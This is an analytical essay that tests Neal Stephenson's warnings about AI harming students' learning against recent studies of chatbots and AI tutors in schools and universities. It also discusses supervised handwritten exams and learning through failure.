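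In *Understanding Media*, McLuhan treats extension and amputation as the same event. He explains in a chapter reproduced on a blog as *4 gadget lover narcissus as narcosis* (2008) that he took the idea from the medical researchers Hans Selye and Adolphe Jonas. They held that the body resorts to "autoamputation" when it can't locate or avoid an irritant. Kuhns also quotes McLuhan's example of the wheel, which took over the work of the feet when faster trade put new burdens on people. Amputation in McLuhan's book therefore relieves strain, while for Stephenson it is a loss that comes with convenience. McLuhan came closer to Stephenson's meaning in a 1966 essay, also in Kuhns, where he wrote that every extension "also extinguishes a part of us".

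The word "amputation" suits the Stanford audience better than it suits students. Those engineers had learned their trade before they adopted each new labour-saving tool, so they had skills to lose and could notice if they were losing them. A fourteen-year-old who has never written an essay has no such skill to lose, but may never learn it if ChatGPT does the writing. Most research on AI and education measures how much students learn, and provides little evidence on whether people lose what they already know.

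### The Eloi

Stephenson says the professional educators whose conversations he follows all report that their students "use ChatGPT for everything, and in consequence learn nothing". He fears that at least one generation will resemble the Eloi, the comfortable and helpless people of the far future in H.G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, who depend on technologies they don't understand and could never rebuild. He compared chatbots to lapdogs earlier in the talk, and now asks who the lapdog really is in a world full of powerful AIs.

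Stephenson had already used the Eloi in his long 1999 essay on computer operating systems, *In the Beginning... Was the Command Line*. In Wells's novel, the Morlocks live underground and keep the machinery running for the Eloi, whom they also eat. Stephenson's essay reverses this arrangement. Its Morlocks are a minority who read books, understand how things work and run everything, while the far more numerous Eloi learn what they know from electronic media that the Morlocks control. One blogger remembered the passage when reading the New Zealand talk, and took it as a further reason to be wary of language models and stay a Morlock.

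The 2025 version leaves out the Morlocks, who matter to the argument. Almost everyone already depends on things they couldn't rebuild, such as antibiotics and telephones, and gets by because somebody else knows how to make them. Such a society risks collapse only if it runs out of specialists. Otherwise, the danger is the one Stephenson described in 1999, that a few people who understand the machines will have great power over everyone else.

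### Do students learn nothing?

Teachers who discuss ChatGPT online probably have the most to complain about, so their reports need checking. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, conducted partly in a philosophy course. In that study, 20% of students relied heavily on chatbots for all their written assignments, so the claim that students use ChatGPT for "everything" is accurate for a substantial minority. Depending on the measure, between 41% and 70% handed over most of the work at least once. More than half of those who clearly used AI denied it, so teachers can't reliably identify these students by asking them.

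A month after the essay, Stephenson cited a new MIT study as some evidence on learning and said it was valuable to see "hard data". He was speaking to a meeting of AI researchers in San Francisco on 18 June 2025, and published the talk as *Emerson, AI, and The Force*.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. One group used a language model, one used a search engine and one had no help. Over three sessions, the people without help showed the strongest connections between brain regions, and the language model users showed the weakest. The language model users also struggled to quote from their own essays. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session and switched methods. Those who had started with the language model and now wrote unaided still showed reduced connectivity in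 some frequency bands.

It is not surprising that people think less about an essay while a machine helps write it, or that they can't quote sentences they didn't write. Only the fourth session provides evidence on whether the effect lasts, and it had too few participants to settle that question. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. They also point out that Kosmyna and colleagues counted the brain connections that were stronger in one group than in another, which doesn't measure overall brain activity. The Kosmyna paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted better in the fourth session.

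The search engine users are a possible exception to McLuhan's rule that every augmentation is also an amputation. They had outside help, but in this small sample they could quote their essays about as well as the people who had none.

Stephenson went on to call the present state of education "brain-stunting", which is a stronger claim than the study supports. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answer "No!" to the question of whether language models make people dumber, and ask journalists not to write about "brain rot" or "damage".

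A better test is to take the AI away and see what students can do. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with nearly a thousand students. It took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and some with no AI.

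Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on a later test that everyone took unaided. The hint-giving version improved practice scores by 127%, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils who used it scored no higher on the test than those who had practised without AI. So the hints prevented the harm, but the practice scores were a very poor measure of learning. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that pupils who used AI were too optimistic about how much they could learn with it.

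Four sessions are too few to show what happens over years. Rismanchian and colleagues studied a much longer period, using records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require the student to move things on the screen. If students were simply getting faster or lazier, their work on both kinds should change together.

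Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, and didn't change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. The drop was probably larger for older students because they do more of their work alone.

Rismanchian and colleagues then examined a maths test that American colleges use to place new students in courses. The software usually matches questions to each student's level, which could distort the result, so they used only questions it had assigned at random. In supervised tests, the odds of a right answer on a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same eleven quarters. A fall of that size would reduce the share of students answering a question correctly from 70% to about 64%. In unsupervised tests, the odds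 rose by 85%, presumably because many students were getting the answers from a chatbot.

This is the most worrying evidence for Stephenson's side, but nobody recorded which students used AI, and the placement tests came from a different group of students than the study times. The true fall in odds could plausibly be between 2% and 44%. Even at the upper end, students would still be learning a good deal, so Stephenson's "nothing" exaggerates a real loss.

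### AI as a tutor

AI affects students differently when a teacher decides how they use it. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. Half of the classrooms used the company's Gemini chatbot in two of their four weekly maths lessons, set to a mode that guides students towards an answer. The teachers set the aims and wrote the opening questions, pupils worked in pairs, and the class discussed the results.

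An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. Pupils in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) more than the others. That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, and Google equates it with more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was also testing its own product, but it acknowledged that the teachers were as essential as the software and that pupils who were already good at maths gained most.

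In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found much smaller gains in a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. During daily remedial sessions, pupils who were behind in maths practised on the Khan Academy website with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what other research would predict for Khan Academy without AI.

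The pupils mostly ignored the tutor. The typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Many of the messages were one or two words long, and about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The AI wouldn't do the work for them, so most pupils had little use for it, which is the opposite of the problem Stephenson describes.

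Access to an AI tutor seems to have lowered students' grades at a large American public university. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. When sections of the same course were compared, students with the tutor finished with grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all courses the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support. Students with the tutor also participated much less in the course's online activities, and the estimated drop in grades was larger for those whose parents hadn't been to university.

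Final grades often include credit for coursework, so a lower grade may reflect skipped activities as well as weaker knowledge. But skipping activities probably also makes students learn less. In Sierra Leone, the AI was part of a lesson that a teacher planned and ran, and pupils couldn't easily substitute it for the class. The university students could treat the tutor as a reason to skip the other activities.

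Students don't always need a teacher's supervision to benefit from AI, at least for a short task. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025) describes an experiment in which 334 university students studied an economics textbook for 25 minutes and then took a test without help. Those who'd had an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher. The test rewarded good answers, and they knew while studying that they wouldn't have the AI during it.

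### What a handwritten exam can do

That is roughly the incentive Stephenson wants to create. He proposes that students take exams in supervised classrooms, writing their answers by hand on blank paper. He says the loss of learning is easy to understand and measure, and could be "counteracted tomorrow" with such exams. They need no new technology, and the only obstacles he sees are institutional inertia and parents who don't want their children seriously challenged.

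In his San Francisco talk the following month, Stephenson still considered a classroom with no electronics the only fair way to find out what a student knows, but he now saw more obstacles. He called the idea impractical because many students had never properly learned to write by hand. It would also give more work to teachers who were already stressed and underpaid.

In July 2026, Stephenson reported in *Writing by Hand is Good for your Brain*, drawing on online discussions, that AI had forced educators back to blue books, the cheap booklets that American students once filled in during exams. Students were struggling to write in them, and teachers were struggling to read the results. He was right when he said in May 2025 that schools could bring the old exams back and in June that doing so would be hard.

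Much of this difficulty comes from the handwriting rather than the supervision. Stephenson, who has written his novels with a fountain pen for about 25 years, also likes handwriting because he believes it engages more of the brain. A school that only wants to keep chatbots out could supervise students typing on computers with no internet connection, which would avoid the problem of bad handwriting.

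It is harder to tell whether supervised exams restore learning or only measure its absence. The college placement tests in Rismanchian and colleagues suggest that supervision restores effort during the test itself. Supervised students spent as long as ever on word problems, relative to graph problems, but got more of them wrong. They had already taken the test once, usually unsupervised, and could practise before the retake. They had good reason to prepare, because the result would help decide which maths course they could enter. An important supervised exam at the end evidently wasn't enough to make up for the lost learning.

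Regular exams throughout school might do better. Students who expect a supervised exam every few weeks have a reason to do their own homework, and psychologists have long known that recalling material in a test helps people remember it. None of the studies here tested this, which would require giving some classes supervised exams and others take-home work, then comparing what the students knew months later.

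Schools can use the supervised exams Stephenson recommends and still allow AI the rest of the time. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compares classes with and without instructor-designed uses of AI. It measured learning with exams that AI couldn't help with, mostly supervised and on paper. The classes with instructor-designed uses improved by 0.32 standard deviations more than the others, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59.

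Cost is the other difficulty. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that supervision everywhere would burden the poorest institutions most. They suggest setting more work that is awkward to hand to a chatbot, like their graph problems, but concede that this will get harder as AI systems learn to read images and operate a web browser for the user.

### Learning by failing

By June 2025 Stephenson was looking for something that exams don't measure, and he returned to the Primer, the teaching book in *The Diamond Age*. In the novel, a self-made lord commissions it for his granddaughter because his own children had every advantage but lack the qualities that made him successful. Stephenson concluded that they lack a "stance", a confidence that they have a fighting chance against whatever obstacles come up. People acquire it by trying difficult things and sometimes failing, preferably with good mentors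 and with friends in the same position. He thinks the most insidious thing about AI is that it solves the problem for users, so they never have a failure to overcome.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Rismanchian and colleagues summarise three experiments by a different Liu and colleagues (2026), in which people did better at maths and reading with AI help, but gave up sooner and did worse when the help stopped.

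Stephenson blames this on how companies build AI, since they raise money by showing that it can solve problems. He thinks AI could in principle make students more self-reliant, and the Sierra Leone trial partly supports him. Gemini asked a guiding question in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2%. Khanmigo also left pupils to struggle with the problem, but most pupils in Tennessee didn't want to discuss the problem, so getting students to use an AI that lets them fail appears to be harder than building one.

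One reader of the talk replied that AI has made it much easier for self-taught people to reach the frontier of a field, and that he sees this among the exceptional young people he works with. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a motivated student can already get good tutoring from AI, but that few students use it that way. If both are right, AI will widen the gap between keen students and the rest. A society could end up with some brilliant people and a great many like the Eloi in Stephenson's talk, who depend on technology they don't understand.

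Stephenson wrote much the same outcome into his novel. He told his audience that two of the three girls who receive the Primer lose interest, while the third, from a poor and abusive home, gains almost superhuman abilities. He said he had been caught up in the techno-utopian mood of the 1990s when he wrote the novel, but was pleased that he hadn't made the Primer work for everyone. He didn't mention that the third girl's Primer relies partly on a person, an actress named Miranda who reads its words aloud to her for years and comes to care for her like a mother.
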